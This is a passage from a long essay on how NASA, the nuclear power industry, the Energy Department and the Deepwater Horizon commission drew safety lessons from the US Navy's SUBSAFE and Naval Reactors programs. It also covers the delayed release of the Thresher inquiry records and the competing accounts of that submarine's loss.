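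Leveson, whose textbook has the chapter on SUBSAFE, also studied the technical authority with colleagues in 2005, while it was new. They built a computer simulation of how safety, workload, money and attitudes at NASA would affect one another. In about three quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk under control for a long time. In the others it did well at first and then collapsed, as people lost interest and problems piled up. These proportions depend on the researchers' assumptions, so they are not a forecast. The simulation was more useful for showing that early success could itself lead to later failure, as it nearly did in SUBSAFE in the 1980s. NASA replaced the authority before anyone could see which pattern it would follow.

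### Starliner

A better test came in June 2024, when two astronauts flew to the space station in Boeing's new Starliner capsule. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four thrusters and docked. NASA later brought Starliner back empty. The astronauts had expected to be away for a week or two but came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

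NASA released its investigation of the Starliner flight on 19 February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The category also includes events less serious than the loss of Columbia. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) explains that $2 million in damage is enough to qualify, and that the cost here was about a hundred times that. Administrator Jared Isaacman acknowledged that NASA had allowed engineering decisions to be influenced by its goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts.

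The fullest account of the findings is in The Space Review's *We failed them*. The investigators interviewed 66 people and identified three root causes:

1. NASA took a hands-off approach early in the program, so it did not know enough about the capsule.
2. Boeing did not do enough systems engineering, and the thrusters ended up operating outside the conditions they had qualified for.
3. The program wanted two successful providers so much that it accepted more risk.

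Tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 showed that the thrusters might overheat. Some then failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without solving the heating problem. As with the foam, NASA saw a part malfunction, got the vehicle back safely, and became more comfortable with the problem.

Some of the people interviewed felt that they had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. NASA had heard this criticism twice before. The Challenger commission found that NASA had required a contractor to prove it was not safe to launch, and the Columbia board found that NASA had reversed the burden of proof again. SUBSAFE's rule about evidence prevents this, because nobody has to prove that a submarine is unsafe if its safety documentation is missing.

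Interviewees also described a bad environment for dissent. People remembered yelling in meetings, and one compared arguing against the majority to "pushing a rock uphill." Roberto (2026), a management scholar who had studied the Columbia accident, thought many of the same problems led to both failures.

But the result was different. Columbia's engineers could not get their concerns to the people in charge. With Starliner, the argument was loud and lasted for weeks, and NASA chose the safer option. Another thruster failed as the empty capsule returned, and investigators found that losing the one remaining backup would have killed a crew. It is hard to know how much credit the technical authority deserves, because SpaceX could also offer another way home and everyone involved remembered Columbia. Dissent at NASA was no more pleasant than before, but I would still count this as evidence that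 it had become more effective.

The way NASA bought Starliner had weakened the agency's technical authority before these arguments started. *NASA on Starliner too much freedom caused the failure*, a post on the opinion blog Behind the Black, quotes the investigators' finding that agreements with Boeing "prohibited" NASA teams from giving feedback during key parts of the design. An engineer cannot use his power to refuse a waiver on a design he is not allowed to comment on. NR's staff, by contrast, can turn up at a shipyard unannounced and stop the work.

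NASA's outside safety panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, also faulted NASA for never declaring a mishap while Starliner was in orbit. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the panel thought this had confused people about who was responsible for decisions and had made it harder for NASA to learn from the event. NR requires a written report on far smaller problems, so it is less likely to argue during an emergency about whether a problem counts as a mishap.

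NASA has since become more cautious. It had talked about flying a crew on Starliner by the end of 2026, but in September 2026 the Associated Press reported that no astronauts would fly on it until 2028 because it needed more safety redesigns (*NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission*, Fortune, 2026).

The published investigation also has a gap similar to the one in NASA's report on NR, because commercial secrecy had much the same effect here as military secrecy had in the Navy. NASA blacked out many details of the thruster failures and helium leaks, partly at Boeing's direction, but far less of the section on management. A company building another capsule can learn a lot about management from the report, but much less about how to keep a thruster cool.

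### Why NASA adopted only part of the model

One possible explanation is that some of the lessons were too general. "Encourage minority opinions" is easy to agree with but hard to put into practice, and NR did not publish a real dissent that NASA could have studied. The Board also left NASA to design the new authority, and the safety center at Langley shows how far NASA's first idea was from the Board's.

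But the Board was specific in its most important advice, listing what the authority should control, who should fund it and what it should not be responsible for. NASA also had every detail of its own accidents, and by 2003 it had been hearing for 17 years that its safety staff needed independence.

The differences between NASA and the Navy explain more. By 2003 the shuttles together had spent about three years in orbit, a tiny fraction of NR's operating experience. NR also changes its designs slowly, while NASA often builds only a few of each vehicle and pushes them close to their limits. NASA will therefore probably always need more exceptions than the Navy.

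This explains the waivers better than it explains the rest. Nothing about space flight requires NASA to fund safety staff from the program they are checking, or to buy an unproven capsule as if it were a finished service.

I think budget and schedule pressure is the best explanation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle program lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident. Meanwhile, NASA kept trying to launch on time for the space station. For 41 of the 60 months before Starliner's crewed flight, the program was within six months of a planned launch. People who always expect to fly soon will find it hard to start a long test or reopen a design.

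NASA is still under pressure. The safety panel expected the agency's workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest since 1960, and worried that departures, budget uncertainty and leadership changes would make oversight harder. The panel's conditions for a sound technical authority include enough resources and real independence from cost and schedule, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026).

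The Navy has also faced pressure from tight budgets and schedules, and it gave in when it deferred Scorpion's SUBSAFE work. An independent authority is meant to resist that pressure, but at NASA the people under pressure could also decide how much independence to give the people checking them.

The reactor details that NR withheld played almost no part in this. The shuttle had no reactor, and neither the Board nor the Starliner investigators traced a failure to anything the Navy had kept secret. When NASA wanted a reactor for a spacecraft in 2004, the government brought in NR to develop it, and the project ended the next year. More detail about how NR had handled its own mistakes and disagreements might have helped NASA a little, but NASA struggled most with lessons it already had in full.

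## Other bodies that learned from the naval programs

Congress, the companies that run nuclear power stations, the Energy Department and a presidential commission on an oil spill also studied how the Navy prevents accidents, some before NASA and some after. They learned from published records, testimony and people who left the Navy for other jobs. The civilian nuclear industry adopted the Navy's type of reactor more than twenty years before it set up a body, led by former naval officers, to make sure that its plants ran their reactors well.

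### Shippingport and the published record

In the 1950s NR developed the reactor for Shippingport, a civilian power station in Pennsylvania. Yang calls it the first commercial nuclear reactor. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held a hearing on the project in 1957, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association. In 1979 Rickover still counted Shippingport among the 153 reactors he was responsible for.

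Shippingport used pressurized water, as NR's submarines did. A power company cannot run a plant without understanding how it works, so the government had to release technical knowledge it would have kept secret on a warship. This was presumably easier because Shippingport did not have to be quiet, survive a battle or fit inside a hull. The government released the knowledge because it wanted a civilian nuclear industry, not because anyone had asked for a safety lesson.

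At other times the government released an account after removing the secrets. In March 1970 Rickover testified to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy behind closed doors for two days. The committee then published the unclassified parts of his testimony as *Rickover Testimony to Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1970).

NR also publishes yearly figures on the radioactivity it releases and the doses its workers receive. In 1978, for example, the total dose to crews and shipyard workers was about a quarter of its 1966 peak, although the number of nuclear ships had nearly doubled. These figures let outsiders follow one part of NR's record without learning anything about a reactor core.

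### Rickover before Congress in 1979

The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 melted part of the core of a pressurized-water reactor, the same general type that NR used at Shippingport and at sea. Eight weeks later a House subcommittee asked Rickover to explain his approach to safety.

In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), Rickover declined to judge the accident itself because he did not yet have all the facts, naval plants differed from civilian ones, and he thought a government employee should not comment when the companies might go to court over who would pay. He also warned the subcommittee against looking for a "gimmick." An admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept breaking down had once asked him for one procedure that NR used to identify faulty equipment. Rickover's program supplied the checklist, but it did not solve the admiral's problem. Rickover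 thought the parts of his program worked only together, so nobody could keep the ones they liked and drop the ones that were "too hard."

If he was right, passing on safety lessons one at a time is unlikely to work. But the claim is also convenient for the head of a program, who can blame any failed attempt to copy it on copying too little. The subcommittee could not test the claim, because nobody had tried adopting NR's practices in different combinations.

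Rickover described his design principles. He said engineers should plan for the worst credible conditions instead of average ones, and build a plant that stays stable without quick action by the operator. They should choose materials that people already have experience with and test each design in a prototype on land. He gave few numbers, but he did say that removing 100 tons of radiation shielding would make a typical submarine only 2 percent lighter and increase the crew's exposure tenfold. A listener could work out that the submarine weighed about 5,000 tons, but not what the shield was made of or where it was.

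He gave much more detail about training, which takes up more than 80 pages after a 23-page main statement. To qualify as a ship's chief engineer, an officer had to pass a seven-and-a-half-hour written exam and then three oral exams. Inspectors who watched a crew at work had to stay for at least two hours, because by then the crew would have stopped noticing them.

Rickover even disclosed that the technicians who maintained the plants' electronics had been "severely lacking" in skill. He had learned this two years earlier and created a five-week course for them. He was more guarded about accidents and near misses. His section on incident reports explains who writes them, who reads them and how the lessons reach the fleet through technical bulletins, but it does not describe any incident.

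Rickover decided how much to tell Congress about the subject it had chosen. It is unclear whether any civilian plant changed its practices because of what he said.

### Naval officers in the civilian nuclear industry

The power companies responded to Three Mile Island by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects their plants and spreads lessons among them. Its first president, Dennis Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the first nuclear submarine, Nautilus, according to Nuclear News' *Ann Winters* (2018).

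Zack Pate had an even closer connection to NR. The American Nuclear Society's *Zack Pate remembered as statesman in nuclear energy industry* (2022) recounts that Rickover chose Pate as his special assistant in 1979. Pate retired from the Navy the next year, joined INPO, and ran it from 1984 to 1998. He also helped found the World Association of Nuclear Operators and encouraged it to adopt many of INPO's programs. INPO continued to choose admirals as its leaders. According to World Nuclear News' *INPO chooses new leader*, Robert Willard, who had commanded two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, succeeded James Ellis when Ellis retired in 2012.

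These careers do not prove that INPO's methods came from the Navy, but some of those methods resemble the Navy's. INPO sends teams to examine how people run a plant, and it accredits training. A set of slides by its former head, Ellis, lists the ways it puts pressure on a company, including tough language, numerical grades, follow-up on problems, pressure from other companies and an effect on insurance rates. Most of these would have been unnecessary at NR, where Rickover could give orders.

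People can pass on knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to tell whether a crew understands a procedure or has only memorized it. The Navy had to approve NASA's reports, but it did not have to approve each lesson a former officer taught. Former officers presumably still had to keep reactor designs secret, but they could teach a utility to run a good drill without discussing submarines.

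INPO also spreads lessons from incidents, which NR rarely did in public. Its members report the performance of individual components, each plant's power history and the number of events, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). A company can use this information to compare its plants with the rest of the industry. Navy shipyards share information in a similar way, but INPO's members are separate companies. Confidentiality probably makes them franker with INPO, but the public cannot see the grades.

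INPO is the only one of these cases with a measured result. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. That is good evidence that plants became more reliable, but weaker evidence about severe accidents, which are too rare to measure this way. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after 1979, so INPO was not solely responsible for the improvement.

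INPO did not prevent a serious scare in 2002 at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure. Until then, people had considered the plant the best performer in its region.

Membership is voluntary, and INPO has trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. The established companies cooperate because they expect an accident at one plant to hurt them all. A startup that has never run a reactor may see only the cost. Ellis, who spent seven years at INPO, gave a talk at Stanford under the title *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry: Why Does It Work and Why Can’t It Be Replicated?*

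In September 1983, after Rickover had left the Navy, the chairman of Three Mile Island's parent company asked him to assess the people who wanted to restart the plant's second, undamaged reactor. In *Rickover's Assessment of Three Mile Island*, Rickover (1983) concluded that they had the competence and integrity to do so safely. His experience made him a good judge of a nuclear organization, but the parent company had chosen him, so his assessment was not fully independent.

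### The 2003 hearing on nuclear weapons plants

The Energy Department owns the plants where contractors make and take apart nuclear weapons. In 2003 it was planning to give the contractors and its own field offices more responsibility for safety, and to reward contractors for finishing work on time. This worried the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that can make recommendations about the plants but cannot regulate them. On 10 September the Board invited NR to the first in a series of hearings, recorded in its *Public Meeting* (2003).

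Thomas Beckett, NR's deputy director, began by warning the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board that "the lessons may not transfer," because other organizations had different missions, cultures, leaders and experience. He left it to the board to decide what it could use.

The board's technical director, Kent Fortenberry, asked how NR could approve so much at headquarters without creating a huge bottleneck. Storm Kauffman, the head of NR's reactor safety section, answered that staff put urgent problems in the fleet first and let other work wait. Beckett added that NR usually refused requests for waivers, which kept the number of requests down. If a waiver seemed justified, NR usually concluded that the requirement was too narrowly written and changed it.

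A board member also asked how NR dealt with surprises. Kauffman gave an example from earlier that year, a problem with "a particular circuit in a particular set of equipment." Staff spent about 36 hours evaluating it and restricted how crews could operate the plant. They then worked overtime on a permanent repair so NR could lift the restriction.

This is a recent incident at NR, described in public by the person responsible for reactor safety. The account shows how quickly to react and in what order, but an engineer at a weapons plant could not tell from it whether the plant had the same circuit. Kauffman had turned a lesson about an incident into a lesson about practice by leaving out the fault. Beckett was more specific about S1W, the prototype whose safety interlocks kept shutting it down, but that story was fifty years old.

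The board was already receptive to these ideas. Kauffman pointed out that some of its past and present members and staff had worked in NR's program, and that some of them had helped write a 1996 board report with similar ideas. The vice chairman, A. J. Eggenberger, had been a contractor to NR for 12 years and said he had heard it all many times. Eight days before the hearing, the chairman, Conway (2003), had written to NR's director to praise practices he thought "worthy of emulation." His letter drew partly on NASA's two reports about the Navy.

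Having former insiders on the board made NR's lessons easier to understand, but probably also made the board less likely to ask hard questions. The Department of Energy's *Meeting Summary* (2003) leaves out Beckett's warning that the lessons might not transfer, though it records that NR very rarely approves waivers and acts as a "Knowledgeable and Demanding Customer."

### What the Energy Department did

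The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board held eight hearings, which covered the Columbia accident and Davis-Besse as well as Naval Reactors (NR). Its *Recommendation 2004-1 to the Secretary of Energy* (2004) asked the Department of Energy to give one central, technically competent authority control over nuclear safety requirements and waivers, and to show that its field offices had enough expertise before giving them more responsibility. NR's testimony was one influence among several, so it is hard to say how much of this the board would have recommended without it.

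The board sent the department more detailed advice that December. *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* (Matthews, McConnell and DiNunno, 2004) described two theories of accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable where many parts interact in unexpected ways and trouble spreads quickly. Other researchers thought that well-run organizations could make such accidents much rarer. Matthews and colleagues used NR as an example of a well-run organization, but its record cannot settle the dispute, because both theories are consistent with long periods without an accident and NR's reactors tolerate errors unusually well.

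They also suggested separating the department's responsibility for safety from its responsibility for getting work done. That arrangement is closer to SUBSAFE's than to NR's, where the director has both responsibilities. They wrote that NR's program managers could not trade safety for productivity, but Beckett had said at the hearing that there was "always a balance" between the two and that the director made the final decisions.

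More basically, the department was struggling to learn from its own accidents. Matthews and colleagues described a release of plutonium in 1994, when storage cans containing flammable material caught fire. The department investigated, set new rules for containers and circulated the lessons. In 2003 plutonium escaped again at the same site, even though the design of the storage cans didn't have to be kept secret from the people who used them.

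The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons plants, also contains NR, but when it looked for safety lessons in 2003, it studied the Columbia accident. Its report, *NNSA Lessons Learned and Recommendations* (2004), left NR out because NR's safety program was already strong, and suggested that NR's methods might be worth studying later. The review team also examined the chemical company DuPont and a book on safety culture. The team could surely have arranged a briefing from NR more easily than NASA did, but Columbia's investigators had published a detailed account of a failure, which the team could compare with its own organization point by point.

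The Department of Energy accepted the board's recommendation in July 2004 and promised in its plan that December to set up "Central Technical Authorities" with a strong role in safety. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2005) accepted a more detailed version of the plan the following August, with conditions.

The board closed the recommendation in May 2014. According to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Closes Nuclear Safety Oversight Recommendation* (2014), the board had still not fully verified the part of the plan on the department's ability to oversee safety. The closing letter, which the Department of Energy lists in its files, gave the department six months to report how it would judge whether its oversight was effective. After ten years, the board could check which commitments the department had kept, but it still had no agreed way to tell whether the plants were safer.

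### SUBSAFE and the Deepwater Horizon spill

SUBSAFE reached the offshore oil industry through the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, when a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroyed the drilling rig and killed 11 people. President Obama appointed a commission to investigate. Ellis and Pate, the two former naval officers who had run INPO, explained their organization to it that August, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

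The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling used SUBSAFE as an example of how a dangerous activity can become safer. It listed 12 principles, including clear written requirements, separation of powers, records of both what people did and why, and special efforts against complacency. It also recounted the loss of Thresher, including the failed pipe joint. All of this was already public, so the Navy did not have to decide whether to release anything.

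Nobody from the Navy needed to check the text either, and the commission seems to have treated the two naval programs as one. It credited Rickover with telling his staff to set up SUBSAFE, which was never part of NR. One of its 12 principles is that a program should depend on written procedures and not on personalities. This describes SUBSAFE fairly, but NR depends heavily on having a good director. An oil company that took the list as a description of Rickover's methods would miss how much they depend on the director.

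The commission's evidence suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the main problem. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked among offshore workers was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission blamed differences in culture and regulation. It also noted that many contractors served both the nuclear Navy and the offshore oil industry. These contractors could meet SUBSAFE's standards when the Navy insisted on them, but their oil customers did not have to hold them to those standards.

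The commission therefore wanted the industry to create a private safety organization like INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's argument that the whole industry's reputation depends on its "lowest-performing members." The American Petroleum Institute already wrote many of the industry's standards, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist and had spent years resisting rules that would have required every company to have a complete safety management system.

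The government made such systems mandatory in September 2010, after the blowout. Britain had taken a similar approach to its offshore industry almost two decades earlier, so any later improvement would be poor evidence for SUBSAFE's influence.

### Sharing reactors with allies

All these organizations learned about safety from the Navy without being allowed to build its reactors, but the United States shares more with its closest allies. Under AUKUS, a partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Its engineers and crews will need protected information about how the propulsion plants work, and the three governments have signed agreements that allow them to exchange it.

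AUKUS is therefore a poor precedent for teaching safety to outsiders. Australia can receive the kind of information that NR withheld from NASA's readers, but only because it has promised to protect that information. A power company in another country cannot learn from a fault in a particular pump, as Australia can.

Sharing with allies can also limit what a government tells its own public. When the UK government considered releasing a review of naval reactors under its freedom of information law, it acknowledged that publication could reassure people about how closely Britain and its allies work together on nuclear safety. But it decided that releasing the full text could damage those relationships, so it published the review with parts blacked out.

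## What the Navy withheld about its own accidents

For decades the Navy taught its staff about the loss of Thresher, and it explained the lessons to Congress and NASA. But by 2019 it had published only 19 of the roughly 1,700 pages of testimony those lessons were based on.

A shipyard that hears about SUBSAFE's rules for signed records can try them and see whether they help, but outsiders can't check whether a pipe joint sank Thresher without evidence from the accident. That evidence includes things a navy would rather keep secret, such as drawings, sound recordings and testimony from officers who might be blamed.

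### What the public learned in the 1960s

The Navy's court of inquiry began on the evening of 11 April 1963, the day after the USS *Thresher* sank. Its president, Vice Admiral Bernard Austin, admitted reporters when he could but closed the sessions that dealt with submarine construction and operating procedures. Duncan's official history, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, counts 121 witnesses. The evidence filled 1,718 pages in twelve secret volumes, according to *Invention and Technology*.

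Rickover's appearance on 29 April shows how the public could hear only part of a witness's testimony. In the open part, Austin announced that the court had so far found no evidence that the reactor plant had directly caused the loss, and Rickover described how safe the reactor was. The two men had agreed on this opening beforehand. Once the session was closed, Rickover told the court that the real problem was the Navy's whole approach to designing, building and inspecting submarines. He suggested temporarily limiting them to a depth of a few hundred feet.

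Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy questioned the Navy behind closed doors on three days that summer. Navy Secretary Fred Korth refused to declassify any of the transcripts and thought releasing even excerpts was risky. The Naval Reactors Historical Association dates the decision to release the transcripts to 1964, when the committee held another hearing. The government printed all four days of testimony in the 192-page *Loss of the U.S.S. "Thresher"* (1965).

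By 1965, the public could read about the brazed joints, the air system and an argument over reactor procedures. The court's transcript and exhibits stayed secret. The Navy eventually put a redacted version of the court's findings online, with 19 pages of testimony, but left out other testimony that reporters had heard in person.

### James Bryant's lawsuit

The Navy nearly released the records much earlier. In April 1998 it began reviewing them so that it could release as many as possible. Eatinger (2020), in *Fifty-Seven Years Later*, writes that reviewers had declassified up to 75 percent of the records by February 2012, when the Navy decided not to publish them. Anyone who wanted them could request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

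James Bryant, a retired captain who had served on three Thresher-class submarines and commanded one of them, requested the records in April 2019, with Eatinger as his lawyer. The Navy refused to speed up the request and told them the records were going through another declassification review. Bryant sued in July.

His complaint to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Bryant v. Department of the Navy* (2019), also describes his attempt to publish an article on deep-diving submarines. The publisher sent the article to the Navy. An officer then told Bryant that it contained classified information and Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information but would not tell him where, so he had to guess what to cut.

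Bryant argued in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Thresher Freedom of Information Act Request Yielding Results* that the court's records should have become public in 2013, when they turned 50. An executive order requires the government to declassify most secrets by that age. But the order does not cover propulsion information, as his team acknowledged in the U.S. Naval Institute's *USS Thresher (SSN-593) Disaster* (2020), so information about the reactor in an accident can stay secret longer than the rest.

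In *Bryant v. Department of the Navy* (2020), Judge Trevor McFadden ordered the Navy to review 300 pages a month, starting in April. The Navy had found about 3,600 relevant pages, so the review would take about a year. The pandemic delayed the first release until 23 September 2020.

According to the Naval Reactors Historical Association, the last of the court's exhibits came out in October 2021, followed by 647 photographs of the wreckage and, in March 2022, senior officers' comments on the court's report. Five batches of internal papers from Naval Reactors (NR) came out between August 2022 and May 2023, including Rickover's letters to the families, drafts of testimony and press releases, and an "off-the-record" memo about a meeting on brazed joints nine days after the sinking. The total passed 4,000 pages, some of them redacted. The association's list runs to May 2024 but shows nothing after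 2 May 2023, and there is no sign of another release by 2026.

### What was new in the papers

Many of the new facts are about people and planning. Bryant's research team collected the most important in the U.S. Naval Institute's *What Did the Thresher Disaster Court of Inquiry Find?*:

- The captain and his deputy had joined the ship three months earlier and had never operated a deep-diving submarine. They planned the dive, and no senior officer reviewed the plan.
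- The chief engineer asked for more engineering drills, but his superiors refused.
- The officers responsible for the reactor controls and the electrical system both missed the trip because of family emergencies.
- Before sailing, the crew checked that the strainers in the air system were in place, the same kind that iced up in the test on Tinosa.

The Navy could have published most of the lessons from these incidents in the 1960s by leaving out the depths and the machinery. Knowing that Thresher's chief engineer wanted more drills, for example, would not have helped a foreign navy build a better submarine. Storm Kauffman of Naval Reactors did something similar in 2003 when he told the nuclear weapons safety board about a faulty circuit without identifying it.

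When the crew checked the strainers, they did as instructed and confirmed that a harmful part was in place. Signed evidence can show that a submarine matches its instructions, but a program that relies on records still needs someone to test whether the instructions are right. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Was the Thresher Ready for Sea?* (2023) reports that engineers did not finish their computer studies of how Thresher could recover from its full depth until after it had sunk.

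### Two accounts of the sinking

The Navy's account starts with flooding, while the main rival account, whose best-known defender is Bruce Rule, starts with an electrical failure. In 1963, Rule analyzed recordings from SOSUS, the Navy's network of underwater microphones, and testified to the court eight days after the sinking.

The two sides agree on much of the timetable:

- **About 9:09:** The crew probably starts blowing air into the ballast tanks.
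- **9:11:** The pumps that circulate cooling water through the reactor stop or slow down.
- **9:13:** Thresher reports "minor difficulties," and the crew probably tries to blow the tanks again.
- **9:18:** The hull collapses.

Rule set out his argument in *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*, a letter on the naval history site NavSource. The recordings showed the submarine's electrical supply wavering for two minutes before a main circuit failed. The failure stopped the pumps, which made the reactor shut down automatically. With no propulsion and with ice in the air lines, Thresher sank intact until the hull collapsed at about 2,400 feet.

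Rule's best evidence against flooding is that nobody heard it. The court had watched engineers in a dry dock fire water at a piece of electronic equipment, at the pressure Thresher would have faced at test depth, and recorded "tremendous force, spray, fog and noise." Rule doubts that a crew in those conditions would have reported minor difficulties, or that anyone could have heard them over the underwater telephone.

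Rule overstates the speed of the water. He claims it would have entered at 1,800 miles an hour, but water at that pressure leaves a hole at only about 200. His main point still holds, because the dry-dock test was deafening at the real speed. Even a two-inch hole, the smallest the court suggested, would have let in roughly seven tons of water a minute, which is hard to call a minor difficulty.

Rule's case is weaker at the start of his timeline, where the crew blows the ballast tanks about a minute before the electrical circuit fails. The crew must already have thought something was wrong. Rule infers that they could no longer use the engines, but a leak would also explain why they blew the tanks.

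Bryant's team takes a position between the two accounts. They doubt there was major flooding but think smaller leaks and poor ballasting had made the submarine about 20,000 pounds too heavy at 1,300 feet. A hole less than an inch across could let in that much water in ten minutes. Spray from a leak that size might also have damaged electrical equipment, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

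The released papers contain evidence for both sides. A leak could have started in many places, since Thresher had 3,326 brazed joints at least two inches across in critical systems. Duncan adds that 28 brazed joints gave way in the shock tests of 1962. No joint that had passed an ultrasonic test beforehand failed. But when the yard stopped testing its old joints that November, it did not tell the Bureau of Ships that it had stopped or how many joints had failed.

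The papers also explain how an electrical fault could have disabled Thresher without a flood. The reactor's cooling pumps could run on the battery at slow speed, but at fast speed they needed power from the steam-driven generators. Thresher ran the pumps fast during deep dives so that it could accelerate quickly. Officers had chosen this at a meeting in April 1961, a few hours before the submarine's first sea trials, and Rickover had agreed. If the generators failed, the pumps would stop and the reactor would shut down. This account does not explain why the generators would have failed.

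The recording that might help settle the question is missing. In November 2021 the Navy released a chart of sounds picked up by the right group of microphones, but from the wrong direction. Rule said this was not the chart he had shown the court.

Accounts also differ on what NR did with the acoustic evidence. In July 1963 Rickover and three of his engineers met the specialists who had analyzed it for the court. The specialists then signed a memo urging great care with their earlier conclusions. Duncan thinks the evidence about the reactor really was weak and did not fit the log of Skylark, the rescue ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Rule claims that NR wrote the documents itself and pressured the specialists to sign them. In *55 Years After Thresher Disaster, Navy Still Keeps Secrets on Sub Loss* (2018), he also recalled that two Navy commanders tried to make him change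 his testimony.

NR may have been right about the evidence, but it had an obvious interest in the answer. NR also learned that no computer run fully matched the sequence the court considered most probable. In a new run of that sequence, with times from Skylark's log and other changes, the submarine reached the surface. These findings were fair grounds for criticizing the court, and the public would have benefited from seeing both sides' data.

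I think Rule has the stronger argument about whether there was a large flood, but neither side has shown what first went wrong. The court was more careful than many later summaries, warning that people might stretch conjecture until it became "accepted as fact." Sullivan didn't mention the acoustic dispute when he gave Congress the flooding account in 2003. The U.S. Navy said in its announcement of the first release, *Department of Navy Releases Records Related to Loss of USS Thresher* (2020), that no evidence found since 1963 would shed more light on the cause.

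### Whether SUBSAFE depends on the answer

SUBSAFE was worth creating whichever account of Thresher's loss is correct. If a joint failed, the program addresses the cause directly. If the electrical system failed first, the crew still died because they could not blow the ballast tanks properly, which SUBSAFE also covers. Bryant's team rejects the idea of major flooding but still thinks SUBSAFE could have prevented the loss. Even if no bad joint sank Thresher, the yard's test results were reason enough for better inspections.

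However, the accounts suggest different priorities. If flooding came first, the Navy should have worried most about pipes and workmanship, but if the electrical supply failed first, it should have worried more about generators, pump speeds and how quickly a crew could restore power. Much of that was NR's responsibility. A chemical company that knew only the usual account of Thresher might inspect its pipes carefully without asking whether an automatic shutdown could cut off the power its staff need in an emergency.

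### The reactor procedure that outsiders could not judge

When Thresher's reactor shut down, the written procedure required the crew to stop sending steam to the engines. Rear Admiral John Maurer, who spoke for the submarine fleet, told the Joint Committee in June 1963 that this may have contributed to the loss. He called the procedures "hard and fast and rigid" and thought the submarine had sunk too far by the time the crew could have finished them.

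Rickover rejected this the next month. He said the procedures were for normal conditions and that he had added a statement that they did not restrict a captain in an emergency. He acknowledged that he had shortened the restart time after the sinking, but said he had been shortening it since the first nuclear submarine.

This argument was public from 1965, but outsiders could not tell who was right without knowing what the procedure required, how long a restart took and how much useful steam was left after a shutdown. In 2020, Bryant's team was still asking for the 1963 procedures.

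Rickover's testimony to the court, released that November, answered one of these questions. He said the heat left in the reactor could make enough steam to drive the submarine to the surface. NR had already developed a procedure for using this heat, and at least one other submarine, George Washington, had something similar. But NR did not approve the procedure for all nuclear submarines until after Thresher sank. According to the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023, nothing released by then explained why.

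There may have been a good reason. Bryant's team reported in The Day's *Did flawed operational rules doom the Thresher?* (2020) that Norman Polmar, who wrote a book about the sinking, thought they were being harsh on Rickover. But the question of when operators should break a machine-protecting rule to save the people aboard matters far beyond the Navy. NR had probably thought about it more carefully than almost anyone, and outsiders could not learn much from its answer without seeing the reasons.

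### Bad welds at Portsmouth

NR says it has never had a reactor accident, so the problems it has disclosed are smaller. Duncan describes one at Portsmouth, the yard that built Thresher. In October 1961 the head of the yard's nuclear division reviewed X-ray images of welds in reactor plants. The yard had accepted them all, but many of the images did not meet the Bureau's standards, and some were too poor to show whether the welds were sound.

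Rickover stopped all reactor work at the yard and sent a team to investigate. The team wanted more welding engineers, formal procedures, and final approval of the images by the nuclear division. In February 1962, 14 months before Thresher sank, Rickover warned the Bureau that seawater pipes outside the reactor plant needed equally good welds.

Duncan published these details in 1990, almost thirty years after the event. He describes what went wrong and how NR responded, but doesn't name the ships or say how many welds were bad. It is unclear whether the Navy had told the public about the stoppage before then.

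Rickover was much quicker to publicize his suppliers' mistakes. In October 1962, he described problems with 99 welds in the steam system of one nuclear plant to about 700 people at a metals conference in New York. The manufacturer had certified all the welds, but only 10 percent met the standard. Another 35 percent had defects that were too large, and the rest were too rough to judge. Several national newspapers covered the speech. Rickover had shared a lesson from a recent incident, with numbers, without revealing a reactor's design. Secrecy rules clearly allowed this when the head of the program wanted to do it.

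### What the secrecy cost

The Navy's reasons for secrecy were strongest in the 1960s. On the day Thresher sank, its crew reported its depth relative to test depth so that anyone listening would not learn how deep it could go. Its sister ships were still in service in the 1980s, when Bryant commanded one. The sound recordings were sensitive too, because they could show a foreign navy what American submarines sounded like and how well SOSUS could detect them.

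In 2020 the Navy said it was still protecting information about weapons, ships and operations, and the privacy of the crew and their families. Those are sensible reasons to redact parts of a record, but they do not explain why the Navy withheld the pages that its own reviewers had declassified by 2012.

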